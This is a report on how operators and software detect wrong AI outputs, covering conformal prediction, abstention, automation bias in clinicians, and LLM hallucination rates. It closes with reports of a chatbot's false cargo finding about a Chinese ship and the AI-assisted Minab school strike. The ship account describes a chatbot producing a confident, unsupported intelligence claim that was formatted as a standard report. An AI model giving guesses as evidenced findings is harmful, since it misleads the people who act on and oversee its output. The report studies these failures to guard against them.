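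Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested this on a model already in use at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The model combines five networks to outline the liver on CT scans. The team ran it on scans from 400 of the centre's own patients and 100 patients from nearly 70 sites in seven countries. Three medically trained readers found that 13 outlines in the first group and five in the second needed substantial correction.

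An ordinary confidence score caught seven of the 13 failures in the first group and two of the five in the second, with false alarms on 20% and 48% of the good outlines. The best detector measured how much of the liver's surface the five networks placed more than 2 millimetres apart. It caught all 18 failures, with false alarms on 12% and 23% of the good outlines. Because failures were rare, only about one in five of the scans it flagged in the first group had a bad outline, but reviewing 59 scans is still much less work than reviewing all 400.

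The team was testing its own detector, and 18 failures are too few to prove that it misses nothing. A detector that missed 15% of failures would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 18. The team set the detector's threshold using 400 other patients, with 52 failed outlines among them. A hospital may have to collect failures again and reset the threshold whenever it updates the model.

*Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* used a single network to outline organs on prostate scans, running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. The amount of variation between runs completely separated familiar scans from unfamiliar ones.

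Li and colleagues argue that combining models doesn't solve the basic problem, since several networks can all lack the features needed to recognise an unfamiliar input. Bennett and colleagues could also be right, because they judged their detector by whether it found bad outlines, regardless of whether the scan was unfamiliar. That test is more useful to an operator, because the harm comes from bad outlines, whether or not the scan is familiar.

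### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a 10% error rate with 99 calibration cases, it works as follows:

1. Set aside 99 past cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. For each case, calculate a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
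3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cutoff, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. For each new case, list every answer whose score would be at or below the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.7, so the list includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. If a model gives a grid disturbance a 55% chance of being a generator failure, a 35% chance of being a line fault and a 10% chance of being a change in demand, the operator would see the first two. A longer list indicates more uncertainty.

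The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that any ordering of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally likely. The new case's score then has the same chance of taking each of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that event the list contains the correct answer. In symbols, the guarantee is

P(correct answer is in the list) ≥ 1 − *α*,

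where *α* is the chosen error rate, here 0.1. The model doesn't have to be good, since a bad one simply produces longer lists. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With only 99 cases, the long-run rate for one particular cutoff could easily be 87% or 93%.

The guarantee applies to all cases together, not to a particular patient or type of case. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black. The lists could contain the right diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and only 62% of the Black patients and still meet the 90% target. In the paper's test on seven skin conditions, the lists met the target overall, but they included the right answer more often than the target for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma, a dangerous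 cancer. A hospital could calibrate each condition separately, but it would need enough past cases of the rare ones.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a model to find tumours on tissue slides from three clinics. The guarantee held for new slides from those clinics but failed at two others. It also failed when the team changed only the proportion of slides with tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee. For Eniolade's kidney models, the share of lists containing the right answer fell from 80–98% at Vellore to 21–25% in Boston. One model gave a single answer for every Boston patient and was right for about 24% of them, the same as if it had labelled every patient ill.

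Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July, and tested them on later ones. The models' lists of possible answers were meant to include the correct one 90% of the time, but the actual rate ranged from 12% to 99.9%. On the three worst tasks, it fell by more than 70 percentage points. The lists on those tasks also became shorter, which made the models look more certain and would have misled an operator who relied on list length as a warning.

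Standard shift detectors flagged all eight tasks and gave almost no indication of which models would fail. Lee found a better indicator, which was how heavily a model depended on its most important input. Two of the three worst models relied most on the sales document number, and almost none of the document numbers in the training data appeared again later. Across 16 tasks from several fields, models that depended more on one input tended to have a larger drop in performance (a rank correlation of 0.85). The indicator worked for one family of models based on decision trees, but not reliably for neural networks. It also gave false warnings. One model above Lee's proposed danger threshold lost only 0.1 percentage points.

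Software can instead adjust the cutoff as outcomes arrive. When Lee tried this, it restored much of the lost coverage, but on one task the lists grew to include at least 74% of the 459 possible answers. Lists that long nearly always contain the right answer, but they give an operator almost no help in deciding what to do.

### Letting the model abstain

In selective prediction, the model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a human operator. A stricter threshold leaves fewer errors among the model's answers but gives the operator more work. The figures below are for an imaginary model that is right in 95% of 1,000 cases.

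| Cases the model answers | Errors among them | Error rate | Cases for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0 |
| 900 | 20 | 2.2% | 100 |
| 700 | 7 | 1% | 300 |

The first 100 cases handed over contain 30 of the model's errors, and the next 200 contain only 13. The organisation has to decide whether avoiding those 13 is worth tripling the operator's workload.

The benefit also depends on how well the operator handles the difficult cases. If the operator gets 15 of the first 100 wrong, total errors fall from 50 to 35. If the operator gets 30 wrong, the total stays at 50. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) recommends training the model and the rule for handing over together, so that the model can concentrate on cases the expert finds hard. It argues that training the model first and then comparing its confidence with an estimate of the expert's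 accuracy is not enough, because the training ignores what the expert does well. Training them together requires records of experts' decisions, which a new installation may not have.

Some researchers have used conformal prediction for this purpose, accepting an answer only when it was the only one on the list. Mehrtens and colleagues consider this a mistake. With two possible answers, such as tumour and no tumour, a model could list both in 90% of cases and give a single wrong answer in the other 10%. Its list would contain the right answer in 90% of cases, which meets a 90% target, but every accepted answer would be wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend methods that directly estimate how accurate the model is above a confidence threshold. As the threshold rises, fewer calibration cases remain above it, and the accuracy a team can guarantee eventually drops. With 10,000 calibration images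 of tissue instead of 1,000, the team could guarantee higher accuracy.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, several models examined images of the throat and digestive tract, and the system abstained where their combined prediction was most uncertain. The remaining predictions were more reliable, both on familiar images and under a change in resolution that simulated different equipment. The test was offline, so it doesn't show how doctors would handle the cases referred to them. Abstaining also doesn't catch high-confidence errors, so the system still needs the earlier check for unfamiliar inputs.

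### Setting limits on the output

Some outputs are impossible however confident the model is. A battery cannot be 110% charged, and a tank that gains 30 cubic metres of water an hour cannot be emptier an hour from now. Software can check each output against these limits and against the fastest change the equipment can make. These checks still work under distribution shift, because the laws of physics are the same in unfamiliar conditions.

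The software should show the operator when an output breaks a limit. If it changed a forecast of 110% charge to 100% without flagging the change, the operator would see what looked like an ordinary forecast of a full battery and miss the sign that something was wrong.

CISA and its partners advise plant owners to set safe operating bounds for equipment, and to add statistical checks as they gain experience. In their example, a maintenance model predicts how long machines will be out of service, and a separate program flags predictions that are far from the usual values. Software can automatically block an output that breaks a physical limit, because it is certainly wrong, but an output that is merely unusual needs investigation, because it may be an accurate warning of a rare breakdown. The agencies warn that if a model controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators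 notice it. An alert alone may therefore come too late.

Most wrong outputs stay within physical limits. A forecast of 60% charge for a battery that will be at 20% is physically possible, so only other evidence can show that it is wrong.

### Comparing with other sources and recent results

On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The companies in the Dow Jones share index lost $136 billion in value, then recovered it three minutes later. The full cause remains unclear, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes part of the drop to trading algorithms that rated the post as reliable. The algorithms apparently did not factor in that no other reliable source had reported explosions. Because the post came from the right account in the right format, comparing it with those sources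 was the check most likely to catch it.

Agreement between two models is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two models choose between "fault" and "no fault", and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong in about 0.3% of the cases where they agree. If half of each model's errors are shared, that figure rises to 2.6%. Two models trained on the same records may share many errors. A physics-based model, like those that forecasters consulted for Hurricane Melissa, makes a better comparison.

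Software can also compare a model's recent predictions with what happened. According to CSET, Google's model for predicting flu from internet searches was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was predicting twice as much flu as there was. People's search behaviour had changed, partly because Google had changed its own product. A running comparison with recorded cases would have revealed the error, even if each week's forecast looked plausible on its own.

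Lee recommends the same kind of monitoring for conformal prediction. With a 90% target, about five of the last 50 lists should lack the right answer, and there is less than a 1% probability that more than ten would lack it by chance alone. On Lee's three worst tasks, about eight of the first ten lists would have lacked the right answer, so a business that learned the outcomes within a day could have found the problem almost immediately. The check can't protect the operator in time if outcomes take months to arrive or nobody records them.

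### Confidence scores from a human expert

A person who has studied a model's mistakes may be able to predict new ones. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, developed this idea for power grids and called it expert-derived confidence. *Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores* (Fallon, Yin and Anderson, 2022) describes the first trial, in which a model used one-minute recordings from the eastern US grid to classify events as either sudden generator disconnections or something less important. It was right about 85% of the time.

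The only expert who took part was a power engineer who had trained control-room staff. The engineer first studied 62 events, each labelled with the right answer and whether the model had found it. The events included 14 errors, each shown next to similar events that the model had classified correctly. The engineer sorted the events into groups and found that when the model falsely reported a generator failure, the recording often had a large spike, a bump in the middle or a distorted signal. The generator failures that the model had missed showed no clear pattern.

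The expert then spent three hours on 62 more unlabeled events, rating from 0 to 1 how likely the model was to be right about each and giving a short reason. The expert started at 0.9 for events that looked like a generator failure and 0.7 for the rest, then adjusted for warning signs. One event with a large spike got 0.6 because the model had been right on only three of the five similar events in the first set.

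The expert's scores did not reliably predict the model's errors (*p* = 0.29, meaning that chance alone would often produce a relationship at least that strong), but the model's own confidence score did (*p* = 0.002). Averaging the two scores gave a stronger statistical result than using the model's score alone (*p* < 0.001). Averaging in the scores of a novice, who had gone through the same steps without knowledge of power grids, did not improve the result. The expert therefore seems to have contributed some information that the model's score lacked.

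Even this is tentative, because the trial had one expert and 14 errors to predict, the events came from the model's own training data, and a smaller *p*-value doesn't prove that one score predicts better than another. Fallon and colleagues concluded that the sorting exercise had not taught the expert where the model fails and planned to add practice rounds with feedback.

PNNL has since made stronger claims in two articles. *Want Better AI?* (2023) reports that expert scores predicted behaviour that the algorithm's scores could not, and that in some analyses confidence scores were twice as accurate when a human provided them. *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) repeats the first claim. Neither article gives the figures behind these claims, so the 2022 results are a safer guide for a grid company considering the method. Those results support showing an expert's score alongside the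 model's, with the expert's reason, which an operator can check against the recording.

Experts can't score every event as it happens, so PNNL plans to find similar events that experts have already judged and apply those scores and explanations to the new ones. A disturbance unlike any judged event would have no close match, so the method would be least reliable for the events that are also hardest for the model.

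## Noticing a wrong output by human judgement

Automatic checks miss some wrong outputs and flag some good ones, so an operator still has to judge both flagged and unflagged outputs. In experiments, trained people who had time to think stopped most recommendations that were extreme enough to look dangerous. They did much worse when the error was plausible or when the model had failed to flag a problem. Showing people explanations or the model's confidence helped in some experiments and made little difference in others.

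### Extreme errors in intensive care

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. The room had a mannequin to examine, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The physician chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the physician could change their doses or ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

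The team wrote the recommendations itself and gave each physician four safe ones and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones called for far too much or too little of one or both drugs. One sharply raised the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. The first recommendation was always safe, so that physicians could build some trust. The team had told them that the system did well on past records but no one had yet tested it on current patients.

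In 228 trials, the physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. Including cases where the physician asked for senior help raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%, assuming that the senior colleague would have caught the error. Physicians with less than five years' experience asked for help more often than the others (70% against 28%).

A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, far more than a hospital should accept. If only 5% were unsafe and physicians stopped safe and unsafe recommendations at the same rates as in the experiment, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and 276 of the 950 safe ones. Only 13% of their stops would be of unsafe recommendations, so a hospital couldn't conclude from a stop that the model was wrong. For that share to reach half, physicians could stop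 no more than about 4% of the safe recommendations. The stops would still be useful, because only 1.2% of the recommendations that went ahead would be unsafe, instead of 5%.

In the experiment, not every stop of a safe recommendation could also be counted as the physician's mistake. No one knows the best dose of either drug for a particular patient, and "safe" only meant that the dose was not extreme. The physicians' own first choices varied widely, even with the same information. A physician who stops a safe recommendation and gives another reasonable dose may do no harm. Stopping is harmful if it delays treatment, or if the model's doses are better on average than the physician's.

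Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the physicians. These physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more when the recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe, but they didn't look more at the chart or the monitor. They had just examined the patient and may have remembered the readings, and an extreme dose is easy to recognise without checking them. An operator facing a less obvious error would have more reason to go back to the data.

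In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse then followed a script and argued against the physician's decision up to three times. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe recommendation they had meant to stop.

The 83% is probably optimistic for a busy ward. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may have stopped more of the doses because they were so extreme. The physicians also had no time pressure and only one patient to think about.

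### Errors that look plausible

The two forms of automation bias are acting on a wrong output and missing a problem that the system did not flag. The first is more common when the error is small enough to be believable.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI that rated each one on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The team secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own, they followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases, or 36%.

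Some of those 65 errors might have happened without the AI, since radiologists working alone sometimes pick the neighbouring category. The test also had far more cancers and AI errors than a real screening programme. It shows that experts can accept a plausible error, but not how often they do in practice.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found a larger effect in an earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical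 reasoning, cautions that these figures can't be applied directly to hospitals, partly because the AI was simulated.

Training people about AI doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received sound advice on all six cases, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three.

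After statistical adjustment, the group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning. That is an average over six cases, three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. The team planted the errors, so the study tested how physicians handle wrong advice. A more accurate chatbot would not by itself make physicians better at catching the errors that remain.

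AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that predictions from deliberately biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, below their baseline. The researchers, led by Jabbour, concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI.

Experience helps people notice wrong outputs, especially when the errors are large. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 radiology residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77% of cases with a correct estimate and 45% of cases with a wrong one. For residents who had completed a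 breast imaging rotation, the figures were 91% and 89%.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the less experienced residents' median confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 4 when it was right to 3 when it was wrong, while the advanced residents' fell from 5 to 1. Some of the less experienced residents may have had doubts but lacked the knowledge to act on them. If so, telling them to be more suspicious would not have been enough.

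*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar difference among nine people reading brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. In Pesapane's experiment, however, even the most experienced radiologists followed 30% of the wrong ratings they saw first. That group included only two of the six radiologists, so the exact figure is uncertain, but seniority clearly didn't remove the problem.

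### Problems the model does not flag

A false alarm at least gives the operator something to examine. If the model raises no alarm, the operator has to decide unprompted that the case deserves a closer look.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The team had deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers was 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

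Wrong marks had a different effect. In 14 healthy cases where the tool marked something suspicious, the readers correctly cleared a median of 21% without the tool and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy case in which the tool marked three areas. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something when working alone, but only two did with the tool. The tool gave the three areas low suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

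These results may mean that the readers searched less carefully where the tool had marked nothing, or that the tool made them less willing to call anyone back for further tests. The second explanation would explain why they both missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. The eye-tracking data offer some support for the first, since readers made slightly fewer fixations per second on the cancers the tool had missed (0.44 against 0.47). AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports on a separate study, in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast.

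The tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers in this test, so the absence of a flag was a poor reason to look less at an area. Looking less at unflagged areas can be sensible if the model rarely misses anything.

Making the model flag more could reduce missed cancers, but it would also take up more of readers' time. Readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases without marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. The research team recommends adjusting the tool to miss fewer cancers without adding marks, which requires a better model as well as a lower threshold.

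### When explanations help

An explanation is supposed to let an operator find the flaw in a wrong output. The Imperial physicians saw four kinds on the screen: a comparison of the recommended dose's value with that of alternatives, a prediction of the dose's effect on short-term mortality, a ranking of the five most important inputs, and three influential examples from the training data.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, found no clear sign that physicians relied more on the explanations when the advice was unsafe. The physicians averaged 94 fixations on explanations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but with only 19 participants, the study was too small to tell whether the difference was real. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type were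 unrelated to how much they looked at it, so a hospital shouldn't choose an explanation method from a satisfaction survey alone.

Pesapane's experiment had a much better result. In another session, the radiologists saw the AI's ratings with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model. They followed 32 of the 180 wrong ratings they saw before making their own, down from 65 without heatmaps. The reduction was largest among the least experienced radiologists, whose rate fell from 42% to 20%.

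Two features of the design could have made the heatmaps look more useful than they are. The radiologists used the heatmaps after two sessions with the same mammograms, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The team also created the errors by changing the AI's ratings. If the heatmaps still reflected the original ratings, they could have contradicted the false ones, whereas a real error would usually affect both the rating and the heatmap.

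*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises a test with 35 neurosurgeons in which heatmaps added little. The surgeons were right about 82.5% of brain scans on their own, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In the biased-model experiment, clinicians' accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 63.9% with explanations, and that increase could also have been due to chance.

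The form of the explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. GPT-4, a language model, gave a second group a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a third group a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, and a fourth group its step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The group that saw the step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group working alone and 7.2 points higher than the group given a single diagnosis.

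Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors, but their other results support this only weakly. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time if they had seen its reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time if they had seen only the diagnosis. The group that saw the reasoning also got slightly better advice, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The reasoning still had an advantage when the team adjusted for the model's accuracy, but it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in all three formats.

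When the top diagnosis in the ranked list was wrong, radiologists chose it 63% to 80% of the time, even though a list of alternatives might be expected to encourage doubt. Each format included only four to seven wrong answers, so a few unusually misleading cases could have changed these percentages a lot. Still, an organisation that plans to show operators a ranked list should first test what they do when the top answer is wrong.

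An explanation is most likely to help if the operator can check it quickly against something independent of the model. A radiologist can see whether a heatmap covers a suspicious area or healthy tissue. A list of important inputs is harder to use, because a model can rely on the right inputs and still recommend the wrong dose. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a model more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

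### Showing how reliable an answer is

Another option is to show operators how likely each answer is to be right. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried this with 72 physicians who had training in AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which contained serious planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy, plus a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case.

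The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points. If it lowered them as much in this trial, displaying the ratings offset about half of the loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

Qazi and colleagues based each rating on the average from three language models of different families, so the ratings were closer to a second opinion than to the chatbot's own confidence score. If all three models shared an error, a favourable rating beside the wrong answer could make physicians more likely to accept it. The trial also can't separate the effect of the case ratings from that of the benchmark figure. The ratings are the more likely cause, since a general accuracy figure doesn't show which three answers are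 wrong.

### Judging before seeing the output

Operators could also form their own judgement before they see the model's, but this gave radiologists little protection in Pesapane's study. In half of the altered cases, they rated the mammogram before seeing the AI's rating. They then changed a correct rating to match the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34%). When they saw the wrong rating first, they followed it about as often (36%). Adding heatmaps reduced the number of harmful changes to 31.

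The Imperial physicians also chose their doses before seeing the AI's, and then changed at least one dose in 46% of trials. Festor and colleagues measured how far the advice moved them:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose).

Suppose a physician first chooses 0.10 units of a drug, the AI recommends 0.50 and the physician settles on 0.18. The physician has moved a fifth of the way towards the advice, so the influence is 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.2. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe recommendations, so a physician can reject an extreme dose and still move towards it. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would have given a colleague a chance to correct the dose.

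Despite the weak result in their own experiment, Pesapane and colleagues suggest that a safer workflow may include an unaided reading and a record of it. Even if the record doesn't stop people from changing their minds, it shows when they did, so they can ask why. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that some radiology residents who changed a rating after seeing an AI's output said they had noticed a finding they had overlooked, while others said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. New evidence is a good reason to change a judgement, but how much weight the AI's disagreement deserves depends on how accurate the AI has been in similar cases.

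### Questions to ask about a surprising output

None of these experiments tested a checklist, but their results suggest some questions that an operator can ask:

1. What is the model's task? Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked people to rate a simulated AI that only had to detect people near railway tracks. Although the instructions explained that it could not assess danger, the position of the people relative to the tracks affected the ratings more than any other factor. An output may look wrong because it answers a different question from the one the operator has in mind.
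2. Have I gone back to the original data? The Imperial physicians looked longer at unsafe advice but no longer at the chart or monitor. A grid dispatcher who receives a strange recommendation should reread the line's current and voltage before studying the recommendation itself.
3. Can I check the explanation against something I can see? If not, it should add little to the operator's trust, since explanations made no reliable difference in the biased-model experiment.
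4. Does an independent source agree? Ratings based on three other models improved physicians' reasoning in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. A separate instrument or a physics-based model may be an even better source.
5. What might the model have missed? The screening readers found far fewer of the cancers that their tool had not marked, so the operator should also search where there is no alert.
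6. If I am about to change my mind, what new evidence do I have? If the only reason is that the model disagrees, the operator should ask a colleague to look at the case, preferably before telling them what the model recommended.

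## Tracing an AI-written finding back to its evidence

Those questions help only if the operator knows that a model produced the claim. A language model's finding often arrives as finished prose, sometimes in a report with a person's name on it. Most of the automatic checks can't assess it, because a sentence about a ship's cargo can't be tested against a physical limit and usually comes without a confidence score.

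A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Its training makes the result fluent whether or not it has evidence for it. The sentence "The ship is carrying machine parts" reads the same whether the model copied it from a cargo list, inferred it from the shipper's name, or guessed.

A standard report format makes it even harder to tell whether a finding is backed by evidence. When a person fills in the usual headings, part of the work is finding the evidence, so experienced readers take the format as a sign that someone has found it. A model can fill in the same headings within seconds, with or without evidence.

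### Measuring how often a model guesses

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. It calls this share the hallucination rate.

A rate of 50% would not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong, because the rate leaves out every question the model got right. If *a* is the share of questions a model answers correctly and *h* is its hallucination rate, the share of its answers that are wrong is

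*h*(1 − *a*) / (*a* + *h*(1 − *a*)).

Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the other 20, so 10 of its 90 answers (11%) are wrong. A second model answers only 40 correctly but guesses wrongly on just 10% of the other 60, so 6 of its 46 answers (13%) are wrong. The second model's answers are slightly less reliable, even though it guesses far less readily.

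The test also covers only factual questions. An analyst who gives a model several documents and asks what they imply runs other risks, such as the model misreading an entry or connecting unrelated records. A model's rate on the test may not predict how well it does this work, so an organisation has to test the model on the kind of documents its analysts use.

Whatever the test result, an operator can't take a confident answer as a sign that the model had evidence. If a model's rate is above 50%, then when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it declines. A replacement model may have a different rate, so an operator who has learned to rely on the old model declining can't assume that the new one will decline as often.

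### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the error for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst in a special operations command had queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts that the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look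 like any other intelligence product.

The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Just before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo, and the operation did not go ahead.

This account comes from four unnamed people, and not all of them confirmed every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN, which attributes the interception plans to all four. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other person said that military aircraft were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The remark about war is that person's judgement, since a boarding might not have led to fighting. Neither the Pentagon nor the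 command commented to CNN.

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN's report also leaves open exactly how the analyst used AI and how officials discovered the error. The chatbot may have invented the cargo, misread a real entry or combined records about different ships. Officials may have looked again because a procedure required it, or because someone happened to be suspicious, in which case the next false report could get through.

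Keating considers the incident a textbook case of automation bias, which is plausible, although no one outside the military knows what the analyst checked. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to ask where their data came from long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about the data's origin. Inconsistent practices across agencies may also have contributed. Schuler, citing CNN, notes that US military and intelligence bodies use different AI systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

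### The school in Minab

In the ship incident, the chatbot seems to have introduced the error. In a much worse case a few weeks or months earlier, the error had probably been in a military database for years before any AI used the data.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death counts differ. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that, as of September, the US military had not officially accepted responsibility, although its regional commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had testified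 that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry in late November.

Outdated target data probably caused the strike on the Minab school. The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, cites a Bloomberg investigation and reports that satellite images had shown dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. Some analysts had noticed the change, but no one had entered it in the main targeting database.

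The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that explains part of what happened. An analyst used a software tool to flag the changes in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

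Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. US forces used it in the opening attack, which hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Its role in the case of the school is less certain, because the evidence comes from unnamed people involved in the Pentagon's internal review who spoke to Bloomberg. EconoTimes relays their account that Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some US Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site.

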